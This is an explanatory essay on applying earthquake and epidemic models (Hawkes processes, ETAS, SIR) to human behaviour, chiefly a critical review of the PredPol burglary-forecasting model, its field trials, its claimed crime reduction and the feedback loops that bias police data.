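# Physical-science models used to predict human behaviour and AI incidents: where they worked and where they failed

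## What a borrowed model assumes

Seismologists, epidemiologists and meteorologists build mathematical models to estimate how many aftershocks will follow an earthquake, how many people a disease will reach, and whether it will rain. Other researchers have used these models to forecast burglaries, shootings, the popularity of websites, wars, market crashes and elections, and more recently the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and incidents in which AI systems cause harm.

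Physical-science models are attractive for studying human behaviour because burglaries come in bursts, much like earthquakes, and rumours pass from person to person, much like measles. But an earthquake model rests on assumptions about how earthquakes happen and how instruments record them, and anyone who applies its equations to burglary adopts those assumptions too. Most of the borrowing involves two models: the Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, and the SIR model, in which an infection spreads through a population until too few people remain who can catch it.

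### From random events to aftershocks

The simplest model of events in time is the Poisson process. It assumes that events occur at a constant average rate and that no event affects any other. Suppose a district has one earthquake every five days on average, a rate of 0.2 per day. The chance of at least one tomorrow is then 18 per cent, whether the last one struck an hour ago or a month ago. The gaps between earthquakes vary, and nearly one in five is shorter than a day, so a few events close together do not prove that one caused the next.

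Real earthquakes cluster far more than this. After a large one, smaller ones follow in great numbers and then thin out. The seismologist Fusakichi Omori studied the thinning after the Nōbi earthquake of 1891 in Japan. He first tried an exponential curve, the usual form of decay in physics, and it fitted badly, as Zhuang and Ogata (2021) recount in their Japanese-language review *統計地震学におけるETASモデル* ("The ETAS model in statistical seismology"). A slower curve worked better, and Tokuji Utsu later generalised it into what seismologists call the Omori-Utsu law:

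aftershock rate = K / (t + c)^p

Here t is the time since the main shock, K sets the overall number of aftershocks, c is a small offset that keeps the rate finite at the start, and p sets the speed of decay. *The Centenary of the Omori Formula* (Utsu, Ogata and Matsu'ura, 1995) reports that p usually lies between 0.9 and 1.5. With p = 1 and a very small c, the rate on day 10 is a tenth of the rate on day 1, and the rate on day 100 is a hundredth. An exponential curve with the same tenfold drop between day 1 and day 10 would fall by a factor of a hundred billion from its day 1 level by day 100.

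The Omori-Utsu law describes one sequence after one main shock. The statistician Alan Hawkes supplied a more general model in 1971, in which every event can set off others. In the notation of most applications, the rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

The first term, μ, is the background rate, the rate of events that no earlier event triggered. The sum runs over all past events, and g shrinks toward zero as time passes after each one, so recent events contribute the most. Triggering, or self-excitation, means this temporary rise in the chance of further events. In versions that include location as well as time, the contribution also shrinks with distance.

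In this example, the background rate is 0.2 events per day. Each event adds 0.25 per day, and that addition decays exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per day. The first event therefore raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.45. Two days later the rate has fallen to 0.29, and after ten days it is almost back to 0.2. If a second event occurs in the meantime, it adds another 0.25 to whatever remains from the first.

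### The branching ratio

Hawkes and David Oakes showed in 1974 that the same process can also be described as a set of family trees. Background events arrive independently, like immigrants. Each one produces a random number of "offspring" events, each of those produces its own, and so on. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of events that one event directly triggers. It equals the area under the curve g, which in the example above is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

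The size of a family follows by adding up generations. One background event has on average n children, n² grandchildren and n³ great-grandchildren, so the mean size of the whole cluster, counting the first event, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1 / (1 − n)

The sum is finite only if n is below 1. At n = 1, each event triggers one more on average, and the expected cluster size is infinite. Above 1, some clusters grow without end. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives n < 1 as the necessary and sufficient condition for the process to settle to a steady average rate, which is μ / (1 − n).

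| Branching ratio n | Mean cluster size | Total events per 100 background events | Share of events that are triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.15 | 115 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 | 90% |

Triggering is a modest correction to a mostly random process at n = 0.13, but it accounts for most events at n = 0.9. Small errors in n then have a large effect. An estimate of 0.95 instead of 0.9 doubles the mean cluster from 10 events to 20. Cluster sizes also vary widely around the mean. In the standard version, the number of direct offspring follows a Poisson distribution, so even at n = 0.9 about 41 per cent of events trigger nothing, and a few very large clusters bring the average up to 10.

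Nobody observes the family trees directly. An earthquake catalogue lists times, places and magnitudes, but not which event caused which, and *Importance of direct and indirect triggered seismicity* states that real data do not allow an unambiguous separation of aftershocks from background earthquakes. A fitted model instead gives the probability that an event belongs to the background. If the background rate is 0.2 when the total rate is 0.29, that probability is 0.2 / 0.29, or a little over two thirds. Its accuracy depends on the estimate of the background rate. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, reports work by David Harte showing that a badly fitted background makes the model count background events as triggered ones, which inflates n.

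### The epidemic model

The SIR model goes back to *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* by Kermack and McKendrick (1927), who wanted to know whether an epidemic stops only when nobody is left to infect. To make the problem tractable, they assumed that the disease spreads by contact, that everyone is equally susceptible at the start, and that one infection gives complete immunity. They also treated the population as constant apart from deaths from the disease, since an epidemic is short compared with a human life.

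The simplest version divides the population into three fractions: S (susceptible), I (infected) and R (removed, by recovery or death).

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The model uses the product SI because new infections depend on meetings between susceptible and infected people. The constant β measures how readily such meetings pass on the disease, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. An infected person stays infectious for 1/γ days on average, and so infects β/γ others when everyone else is still susceptible. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R₀. The infection dies out if R₀ is below 1, but if R₀ is above 1 it spreads until the susceptible fraction has dropped to 1/R₀, after which each case causes less than one new case.

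Suppose R₀ is 2.5 and γ is 0.13 per day, as in an example in *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves*, and one person in a thousand is infected at the start. The number of cases at first doubles about every three and a half days. By day 20, 4.4 per cent of the population is infected. This share peaks at 23 per cent around day 37, then falls to 6 per cent by day 60 and about 1 per cent by day 80. At the peak, 60 per cent of people have caught the disease, but those who are still ill go on infecting others, so 89 per cent eventually catch it.

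In Kermack and McKendrick's 1927 model, an epidemic can end with many people still susceptible and without the germ growing any weaker. They also pointed out that small changes near the threshold greatly affect the outcome. With R₀ at 0.9 an outbreak stays small, while at 1.1 about 18 per cent of the population eventually falls ill.

The two models are closely related. In the general form of the 1927 theory, new infections equal the number of people still susceptible multiplied by a sum over all past infections, each weighted by how infectious it still is. Holding the number of susceptible people fixed and adding a trickle of cases from outside gives the Hawkes equation for average rates. The reproduction number and the branching ratio then both measure how many new cases one case directly causes. An epidemic can have a reproduction number of 2.5 for a few weeks because it gradually runs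 out of susceptible people, which slows its spread. The ordinary Hawkes process has no such limit, so its branching ratio has to stay below 1 from the beginning.

### What can be borrowed

Seismology's standard model today, the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS), was itself borrowed. Zhuang and Ogata trace both the idea and the name to branching models of infection from the 1940s. Utsu had noticed that large aftershocks have aftershocks of their own. When Yosihiko Ogata published ETAS in 1988, he dropped the distinction between earthquakes that trigger others and earthquakes that are triggered. In ETAS every earthquake does some triggering, the large ones much more, and the effect fades by the Omori-Utsu law. Other fields later borrowed from seismology. In 2011 George Mohler and colleagues adapted the aftershock model to burglary. In 2012 Sebastian Meyer and colleagues drew on the earthquake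 literature to build a model of meningococcal disease, which Reinhart describes, and fitted it to 636 infections in Germany.

A field can borrow three different things from a physical-science model. The least demanding is a mathematical form. Anyone with a list of dated events can fit a background rate and a fading term and estimate n. A form can be useful without any theory behind it. The formulas in ETAS are empirical summaries of past sequences, yet *Basic models of seismicity* (Zhuang, Werner and colleagues, 2011) cites two studies in which ETAS described short-term activity better than a model derived from the physics of faults.

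A claim about mechanism is much stronger. It holds that the earlier event caused the later one, so that preventing the first would have prevented the second. The fitted equation alone cannot show this, because events also cluster when they share a common cause, even if none triggers another. At a geothermal site in Basel, engineers pumped water into deep rock and the ground shook repeatedly. Researchers who fitted ETAS to the record found, as Zhuang and Ogata report, that the background rate rose and fell with the pumping. A model with a constant background rate would have had to attribute the extra background earthquakes to triggering by earlier ones.

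The family tree of events is itself an interpretation. The Hawkes equation adds up contributions from all past events, and *Topological properties of epidemic aftershock processes* (2019) contrasts this sum with the traditional reading, in which each aftershock has exactly one parent. A case of disease usually does have one parent, the person who passed on the infection, but assigning one to an earthquake may be only a convenient way of counting when several earlier earthquakes each added a little stress to the fault.

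The third thing is a way of testing forecasts. Seismologists score a forecast by its log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the forecast rate at the moment of each event, minus the total number of events the forecast expected. A forecast scores well if its rates are high when events occur and low the rest of the time. Suppose two earthquakes occur on different days in a ten-day period. One forecast gives a steady rate of 0.2 per day, and another gives 0.6 on the days of the earthquakes and 0.1 on the other eight. Both expect two events in total, but the second scores 2.2 points higher because it gave what happened nine times the probability.

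An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, compares competing models in this way, region by region, and Ogata (2013), in *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research*, argues that any new method should have to show an improvement over the standard models. Meteorology has equivalents, such as ensembles (many runs of a model from slightly different starting points) and scoring rules for stated probabilities. Testing is the easiest of the three to borrow, because it needs only forecasts made in advance and a record of what followed. Yet people who borrowed the Hawkes process seem to have adopted testing the least. Zhuang and Ogata wrote in 2021 that applications outside seismology had mostly stopped at estimating parameters and explaining results.

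### Category errors and poor fits

No model fits exactly, but a poor fit is often tolerable. For example, the basic SIR model assumes everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real contacts are structured and limited (Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi, 2026, *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*), so the predicted peak may be too high or come on the wrong day. There will still be a peak, though, and better contact data will improve the forecast.

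A category error is worse. It means applying a model to a subject that lacks a property the model's conclusions depend on. The SIR model's main conclusion, that the outbreak ends on its own, depends on lasting immunity. People who recover from gonorrhoea have no such immunity and can catch it again at once. Epidemiologists use a different model for such diseases, called SIS because people who recover return to the susceptible group. With the same values as before, an R₀ of 2.5 and a recovery rate of 0.13 per day, 4.6 per cent of the population is infected on day 20 under SIS and 4.4 per cent under SIR. Ordinary case counts could not distinguish the two. On day 80, about 1 per cent is infected under SIR, while under SIS the share is 60 per cent and stays there indefinitely.

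An SIR model fitted to the first three weeks would have matched the data closely but wrongly predicted that the disease would die out. More careful estimates of β and γ would not have corrected the forecast. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a borrowed model suits its new subject, particularly when the data cover only the growth phase.

### Five conditions

Most of the assumptions behind the physical models reduce to five conditions. How much a failed condition matters depends on what the forecast is for.

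1. The assumed mechanism is real. A large earthquake disturbs the rock around it and does set off smaller ones nearby. Short-term forecasts can sometimes survive without this condition, since clustering of any origin makes recent events informative. Advice about prevention cannot.

2. Recording does not depend on the forecast. A seismometer registers a tremor whether or not anyone predicted one there. The record may still have holes. Ogata describes how overlapping seismograms hide many aftershocks in the first hours after a main shock, and Utsu and colleagues warn that the missing events distort estimates of the constant c. But the holes depend on the earthquakes and not on anybody's forecast, and seismologists can estimate their size and correct for them. Where a forecast decides who looks and where, it changes the data from which the next forecast is made. That is a feedback loop.

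3. The subjects do not react to the forecast. A fault slips or holds regardless of what seismologists publish about it. Epidemiology is already on weaker ground here, because people who hear of an outbreak may keep their distance or get vaccinated, and β then falls. A forecast of a large epidemic can be wrong because people believed it.

4. Parameters stay stable over the horizon of the forecast. Some aftershock sequences have followed the Omori-Utsu law for more than 120 years, according to Ogata. The condition can fail in rock too: Zhuang and Ogata cite a study of Oklahoma and Arkansas in which both the background rate and the triggering parameters changed where people had injected fluid underground.

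5. Enough outcomes exist to test the model. Jiancang Zhuang, Ogata and David Vere-Jones used a catalogue of 19,139 Japanese earthquakes to check the assumptions of ETAS one at a time, among them the assumption that main shocks and aftershocks have the same distribution of magnitudes. Some of the assumptions failed, Reinhart reports, and the result was a revised model.

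## An aftershock model for burglary

After a burglary, nearby houses are more likely to be burgled for a while, much as places near a recent earthquake are more likely to have another. Criminologists call a second burglary at the same address a repeat, and a burglary soon afterwards at a nearby address a near repeat. *Quantifying Crime Prevention Potential of Near-Repeat Burglary* lists seven US cities where researchers have found near repeats, including Newark and Long Beach.

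The usual explanation is that burglars come back because they know the weak points of a house they have broken into and can guess at those of the houses around it. Serial offending could plausibly account for much of the repeat and near-repeat burglary in Edmonton, Canada, in 2007 and 2008, according to *Examining the Boost Account for Repeat and Near Repeat Burglary in Canada* (2025). But burglars may also hit a house several times because it was an easy target all along, in which case the burglaries have a common cause.

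Simple counts of near repeats do not distinguish between these explanations, and they also include coincidences. *Examining the extent of repeat and near repeat victimisation of domestic burglaries* reports that in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, 2.2 per cent of burglaries were near repeats when the limit was 100 metres and seven days, and 12.7 per cent were when the distance was extended to 300 metres. If burglaries fell at random, the count would grow ninefold, in proportion to the area of the circle. It grew about sixfold, so there was some real clustering close to the first burglary, but chance probably explains many of the pairs.

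In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2011) studied the residential burglaries that Los Angeles police recorded in an 18 by 18 km part of the San Fernando Valley in 2004 and 2005. They plotted the time between every two burglaries less than 200 metres apart. Short gaps were far more common than long ones, whereas a constant burglary rate would make all gaps up to 50 days about equally common. The same plot for Californian earthquakes less than 110 km apart has a similar spike at short gaps.

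A street that is risky for only a few weeks can produce this spike, but one that always has many burglaries cannot, because it adds pairs of burglaries equally at every time gap.

### Sorting burglaries into background and aftershocks

The 2011 model is a Hawkes process in space and time. The expected rate of burglaries at time t and location (x, y) is

λ(t, x, y) = ν(t) μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tᵢ, x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ)

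Here μ(x, y) is a fixed map of background risk, and ν(t) raises or lowers the whole map over time, for instance because burglars prefer weekdays, when people are at work. For each earlier burglary, the sum adds a contribution g that depends on how long ago and how far away it happened.

The burglary model differs from the earthquake model, ETAS, in two main ways. Burglaries have no magnitude, so in the model each one triggers the same number of others on average. Seismologists also spent decades working out a formula for how aftershocks fade, but nobody had one for burglary, so Mohler and colleagues estimated the shape of g from the data.

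They ran into a circular problem. Anyone who knew which burglaries were background and which were triggered could easily estimate μ and g. Anyone who knew μ and g could work out how likely each burglary was to be background. They solved it with stochastic declustering, a method from seismology that starts with a guess and improves it in rounds:

1. For each burglary, draw at random whether it was background or had a particular earlier burglary as its "parent", using the current probabilities.
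2. Estimate the background from the burglaries drawn as background, and g from the distances and times between the others and their parents.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate every probability, and start again.

As with earthquakes, the probabilities in step 3 are shares of the total rate, but here each possible parent has its own share. If the background rate at a house is 0.03 at the moment of a burglary, and two earlier burglaries nearby add 0.05 and 0.02, the total rate is 0.10. The burglary then has a 30 per cent chance of being background, a 50 per cent chance of being an aftershock of the first and a 20 per cent chance of being an aftershock of the second. The probabilities converge over many rounds.

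Mohler and colleagues tested the procedure on five simulated datasets for which they knew the true values. It estimated the number of background events to within about 1 per cent. It was less accurate on distance, overestimating the spread of aftershocks in one direction by 35 to 76 per cent.

The simulations show that the method works on data that consist of a fixed background plus triggering. In the equation, though, only ν(t) can change the background rate over time, and it changes the rate in every neighbourhood by the same proportion. If burglaries rise in one neighbourhood for an autumn because of something local, the model can only treat the extra burglaries as aftershocks. The earthquakes at Basel posed the same problem, but the engineers there had a record of the pumping.

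### What the fit found

After 75 rounds, the procedure classed 706 of the 5,376 burglaries in the dataset, or 13.1 per cent, as triggered. About 63 per cent of those were at the same house as the burglary that triggered them, so triggered burglaries at a different house made up only about 5 per cent of all burglaries. The branching ratio of 0.13 indicates a much weaker aftershock effect than one might infer from the early histogram.

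The direct effect reached 50 to 100 metres from the first house, and extended further along streets than across them. It was strongest in the first day or two, which Mohler and colleagues attributed to one burglar breaking into several neighbouring houses in a spree. It rose again at about seven days, perhaps because burglars or their victims keep weekly routines.

After seven to ten days the extra risk fell to an intermediate level and then stayed roughly flat for several hundred days. This might be because burglars remember a good target for a year, but a house that is permanently easy to break into would produce much the same pattern, and two years of data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that separating these two kinds of clustering is difficult in general.

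Later work has not settled the matter. *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes* (2026) fits a Hawkes model to 414,073 Chicago burglaries and finds that burglary in a police district strongly raises the later burglary rate there. But Chicago has only 22 police districts, averaging more than 25 square kilometres. Clustering on that scale could come from anything that affects a whole district for a time, so it is weak evidence that burglars return to the same street.

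### The comparison with hotspot maps

Mohler and colleagues tested the model's forecasts against those of a "prospective hotspot map", an existing method that scores each place by recent burglaries nearby. Newer and closer burglaries count more, and one from four weeks ago has a fifth of the weight of one today. The map left out burglaries more than two months old or 400 metres away. In effect, it had an aftershock term but no background term.

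For every day of 2005, Mohler and colleagues used each method to rank the 200-metre squares in the area from earlier data alone, then counted how many of the next day's burglaries fell in the top squares. With 10 per cent of the area flagged, the aftershock model's squares contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries (25 per cent) and the hotspot map's contained 547 (21 per cent).

They then tuned both methods to catch as many burglaries as possible. The best version of the hotspot map used burglaries from the past 39 weeks instead of eight, and within 200 metres instead of 400. It still caught fewer burglaries than the model at every percentage of area flagged, though the gap narrowed at some percentages. Both methods had an unfair advantage in this round because they were tuned and scored on the same year's burglaries.

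The tuning result suggests that the original map lacked information about long-run burglary rates, because a map with a nine-month memory mostly shows which places have a lot of burglary in general. Mohler and colleagues attributed the gap between 660 and 547 to the rival's lack of a background rate. They did not report how well a simple long-run count of burglaries per square would have done, which would have shown how much the aftershocks added.

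### The field trials

The model went into use in Los Angeles later in 2011. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department and two divisions of the police in Kent, England. They divided each division into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and used a simpler equation for the rate in box n:

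λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Every box has its own background rate μₙ, but all boxes share the same branching ratio θ and decay rate ω. The sum covers only past crimes in the same box, so a burglary no longer raises the predicted risk for a house next door that falls in another box. The model also loses the long plateau, because an exponential curve starts falling immediately. Software re-estimated the model at 4 a.m. every day from the previous 365 days of crime reports.

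Olinde and Short, in *A Self-limiting Hawkes Process*, fitted the same kind of equation to burglaries in Chicago. In the busiest of their squares, which were 1,500 feet (457 metres) wide, the background rate was 0.092 burglaries per day, the branching ratio 0.393 and the decay rate 0.089 per day. A burglary therefore adds 0.393 × 0.089 = 0.035 to the daily rate at first. If there are no other burglaries in the meantime, this increase falls to 0.032 after a day, when the total rate is 0.124, or 35 per cent above the background. After 30 days the increase is only 0.002, less than 3 per cent of the background rate. The chance of at least one burglary in a day is 8.8 per cent at the background rate, 11.6 per cent a day after a burglary and 9.0 per cent after 30 days.

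Another of the ten squares had a background rate of 0.051. The day after a burglary, its rate was 0.067, still well below the busiest square's rate with no recent burglary. Anyone choosing between the two would pick the busiest square whether or not the other had just had a burglary.

Aftershocks matter more in smaller boxes. About nine boxes of the Los Angeles size fit into one Chicago square, so each would have a background rate of about 0.01. If all the aftershocks fell in the box where the first burglary happened, its rate would be four times the background the next day and about 25 per cent above it after a month. With boxes this small, an aftershock term could in principle reorder the list every day.

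A crime analyst and the model each chose 20 boxes for every 12-hour shift (in one division, every 24 hours). The Los Angeles analysts worked mainly from maps of the past week's crimes, while the Kent analyst paid more attention to where known offenders lived and worked. In Los Angeles, a random draw decided each day which set of boxes the officers received. The two kinds of map looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew that both were in use. The trial ran for a total of 510 days across the three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013.

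Patrols can prevent the crimes that a forecast predicts, so Mohler and colleagues also measured accuracy on boxes that officers never saw. Officers in Kent saw none of the boxes, and those in the Southwest division of Los Angeles saw only the set chosen in the draw.

| Division | Model | Analyst | Map of past 7 days | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone (Kent) | 9.8% (60 of 615 crimes) | 6.8% (42 of 615) | 6.2% | 0.1% |
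| Sevenoaks (Kent) | 6.8% (39 of 576) | 4.0% (23 of 576) | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest (Los Angeles) | 4.7% (46 of 986) | 2.1% (20 of 933) | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The model predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts. The counts are small, but chance would produce gaps this large only three or four times in a hundred in the Kent divisions, and about once in a thousand in Southwest. This is good evidence that the model beat the analysts, but they were easy to beat. None of the three analysts did measurably better than a simple count of the past week's crimes, and between 8 and 19 per cent of the boxes that analysts chose in the five divisions had no crime during the entire trial.

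Five of the 2015 paper's seven authors had a financial interest in the result. Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham had co-founded PredPol, which sold such forecasts to police departments, and they and three other authors held stock in it. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses the founders' roles and the stockholdings, but it omits that an earlier version listed the three other stockholders as members of the company's board of advisors. Random assignment limits how far such interests can affect a result, but they make independent tests more important. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that one later analysis of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that they almost never matched reported crime.

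### The 7.4 per cent reduction in crime

The best-known result of the trials is that patrols guided by the model reduced crime by 7.4 per cent. This result is much less well supported than the accuracy figures because it does not come from comparing model days with analyst days.

Mohler and colleagues compared the number of crimes in a division each day with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On model days, every additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. Officers spent about 31 minutes per box per day, which works out at 4.3 fewer crimes a week. That is a 7.4 per cent reduction from 58.17, the regression's estimate of weekly crimes in a hypothetical division where nobody patrolled the boxes. Mohler and colleagues extrapolated from this to savings of $17 million a year across Los Angeles.

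The random draw decided which boxes officers received, but how long they spent there depended on how much free time they had. On a day with many calls, officers have less time for the boxes, and there may also be more crime, so patrol time and crime could move in opposite directions even if patrols deterred nobody. Mohler and colleagues inferred from the distribution of visit lengths that calls did limit patrol time. Patrol time also rose during the trial in two of the three divisions. The regression had no term for a trend, so any general fall in crime there would have counted as an effect of patrols.

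The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about 1 to 14 per cent. On analyst days the estimated effect per minute was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its own standard error, so the data are compatible with the model's and the analysts' patrols being equally effective per minute.

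Because days were randomly assigned to the model or the analyst, the published crime totals can be compared directly. Southwest had 981 crimes on its 117 model days and 986 on its 117 analyst days. Foothill had 346 on 62 model days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day on model days and 8.9 on analyst days. Across all three areas, there was about 1 per cent less crime on model days, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of 6 per cent in either direction. This does not refute the 7.4 per cent estimate. If both regression estimates were right, model days should have had only about 4 per cent less crime than analyst days, and the trial was too small to detect that difference.

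In *Micro Places*, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University nevertheless classes the study as "very rigorous" and the intervention as "effective". "Very rigorous" suits the accuracy test better than the crime-reduction result, which rests on the non-randomised part of the data.

Small crime counts make predictive policing hard to test. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020) argues that trials with small boxes lack statistical power even in a large city with a lot of property crime. In a Philadelphia experiment with another forecasting method, marked police cars cut property crime by 31 per cent. Jerry Ratcliffe, who helped run the experiment, told a workshop that this reduction amounted to three crimes in three months, according to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). A systematic review by Youngsub Lee and colleagues,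 *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), found 161 relevant studies and judged the evidence strong in only six.

### Where the accuracy came from

The model correctly predicted more crime than the analysts did. It combined a background rate for each box with an aftershock term, and the boxes it selected are a good indication of which part accounted for most of its success.

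In Southwest, 97 per cent of the boxes the model listed on a given day were listed again the next day, 75 per cent were still listed after 15 days, and 62 per cent after 30 days. If aftershocks had driven the ranking, boxes would have joined the list after a crime and dropped off as the effect faded. At the decay rate from the busiest Chicago square, 93 per cent of the effect is gone after 30 days. The listed boxes look much more like places that have a lot of crime all year round.

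The Los Angeles analysts came closer to chasing aftershocks by putting their boxes where crimes had just happened. Only 27 per cent of the boxes recurred the next day, and 3 per cent after a month. Their boxes contained less than half as much crime as the model's. In Maidstone, where the analyst's boxes clustered around places known offenders frequented, the model's lead was smaller.

In the Los Angeles trials, the model had to forecast car theft and theft from vehicles as well as burglary, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Mohler and colleagues had written in 2011 that near repeats play less of a role in car theft, and that for such crimes a simple long-run average would probably predict better than a map built around near repeats.

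Aftershocks that fade slowly could also keep boxes on the list for weeks. In one of the ten Chicago squares, the fitted effect took 34 days to fall by half. But the estimates were very unstable. Olinde and Short found half-lives from an hour and a half to 34 days, and branching ratios from 0.05 to 0.60, all for the same crime in the same city. The model failed their test of fit in all ten squares, possibly because the real effect does not fade exponentially. When an aftershock lasts for months, treating it as background instead makes little difference to a forecast. The distinction matters a great deal for prevention, though, because arresting a burglar to prevent repeat burglaries only works if the same burglar is returning.

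There is some evidence that the aftershock term adds accuracy. Reinhart describes a 2014 study in which Mohler found that a combined model beat versions with only fixed hotspots or only near repeats. That study tested forecasts of violent crime against historical records, though, and burglary may behave differently. The field trials included no such comparison. An obvious baseline would have been a map of the past year's crimes in each box, which any police department could make with a spreadsheet. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop about a Swedish study in which past crimes alone predicted well, although additional data improved the forecasts somewhat. A 2018 National Academies report, quoted in *Was the pope to blame?*, found it difficult to distinguish predictive policing from ordinary hotspot policing.

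Even the background rate depends partly on policing, whereas for a fault it is roughly fixed. Police had been patrolling these streets for years before anyone fitted a model, and Olinde and Short point out that the recorded burglaries already reflect whatever those patrols prevented. They tried adding a term for this, in which each burglary lowers the rate by about 3 per cent for the next day or so because police respond to it. The new term improved the forecasts in four of the ten squares. Once patrols follow the model's forecasts, they create a feedback loop by changing the burglary data used for later forecasts.

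## Predictive policing in use: forecasts that shape their own data

Seismologists can see when they forecast earthquakes in the wrong place, because their instruments still record the ones that happen elsewhere. Police records do not always allow that check. People rarely report their own drug purchases, so most drug offences enter the records only when officers come across them on patrol. A forecast that sends patrols to one neighbourhood therefore adds drug crimes from that neighbourhood to the database, while the same offences elsewhere go unrecorded. The next forecast is then based on records that seem to confirm the last one.

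*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls such crimes discovered incidents, and calls those that residents phone in reported incidents. A forecast can also distort reported crime, but usually in the opposite direction. If a patrol car scares off a burglar, nobody reports a burglary, so a correct forecast looks like a false alarm.

### Drug crime in Oakland

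PredPol, the company that sold the aftershock model to police forces, had published its algorithm, so outsiders could run it on other data. Kristian Lum and William Isaac did this for Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a synthetic population of Oakland (a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics) with a national health survey from 2011.

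By this estimate, drug users lived all over the city, roughly in proportion to population. But two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. Patrols sent to the grid squares it flagged would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The forecasts reproduced an imbalance that was already in the records, without any feedback loop.

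In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac modelled the feedback loop. Each day, they added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded in the flagged squares, to represent what extra officers would find, and gave the enlarged records to the algorithm for the following days. The gap between the predicted crime rates of flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than with the original data. The 20 per cent was an assumption. Nobody had measured how many more drug crimes officers find when a forecast sends them somewhere, and the strength of the loop depends on that number.

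PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and The Markup (2021), a US news outlet that investigates technology, notes that the Oakland study did not use the company's actual predictions. Lum responded to the objection about drug crime in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She and Isaac had picked drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on it. She added that the feedback result would hold even if their map of drug use were wrong, because the extra crimes that patrols discover would make even a representative set of records unrepresentative. Her argument is correct, but it applies only to crimes that patrols discover.

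### Two districts and one officer

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each ball in the urn is a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day has two steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

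The share of black balls is therefore both the record of past crime in B and the chance that the officer goes to B tomorrow. Ideally, each district's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

Suppose first that the two districts have identical crime rates. Each district's share of patrols eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With 30 red balls and 10 black ones, A ends up with 75 per cent of patrols on average. The officer never learns that the districts are alike, because each district's records grow in proportion to the visits it receives.

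Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 per cent. If the urn starts out evenly split, 52.4 per cent of new records come from B. But once B's share of the balls rises to 52.4 per cent, B receives more visits and also yields more crimes per visit, so 54.8 per cent of new records come from B. When its share of the balls reaches 54.8 per cent, its share of new records is 57.1 per cent. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of old ones, so its share of the balls keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols.

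The proof is about the long run. With ten balls of each colour at the start, B's share on the average path reaches two thirds only after about 30,000 recorded crimes, which would take nearly 800 years at one visit a day. Over any realistic period, luck in the early records would matter far more than the difference between 10 and 11 per cent.

Patrols concentrate in one district much faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day, and deleted each record with a probability of 1 per cent per round. Within 1,000 simulated days, the busier district was receiving nearly all the patrols, although it had only 57 per cent of the incidents. Real deployments could be worse, because PredPol listed the 20 highest-ranked boxes instead of drawing at random. Under such a rule, a district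 that leads by a single record gets every patrol and every newly discovered incident.

### When residents report crimes too

Reports from residents arrive from both districts every day, wherever the officer is. Let d be the weight that the forecast puts on discovered crimes, 1 − d the weight on reported ones, and y the share of patrols that B receives. New records then accumulate at these average rates:

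from A: 0.10 × [d(1 − y) + (1 − d)]

from B: 0.11 × [dy + (1 − d)]

The process settles where B's share of new records equals y. The table shows that value for two pairs of crime rates.

| Weight on discovered crimes | B's share of patrols (A 10%, B 11%) | B's share of patrols (A 10%, B 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
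| 0% (correct split) | 52.4% | 66.7% |

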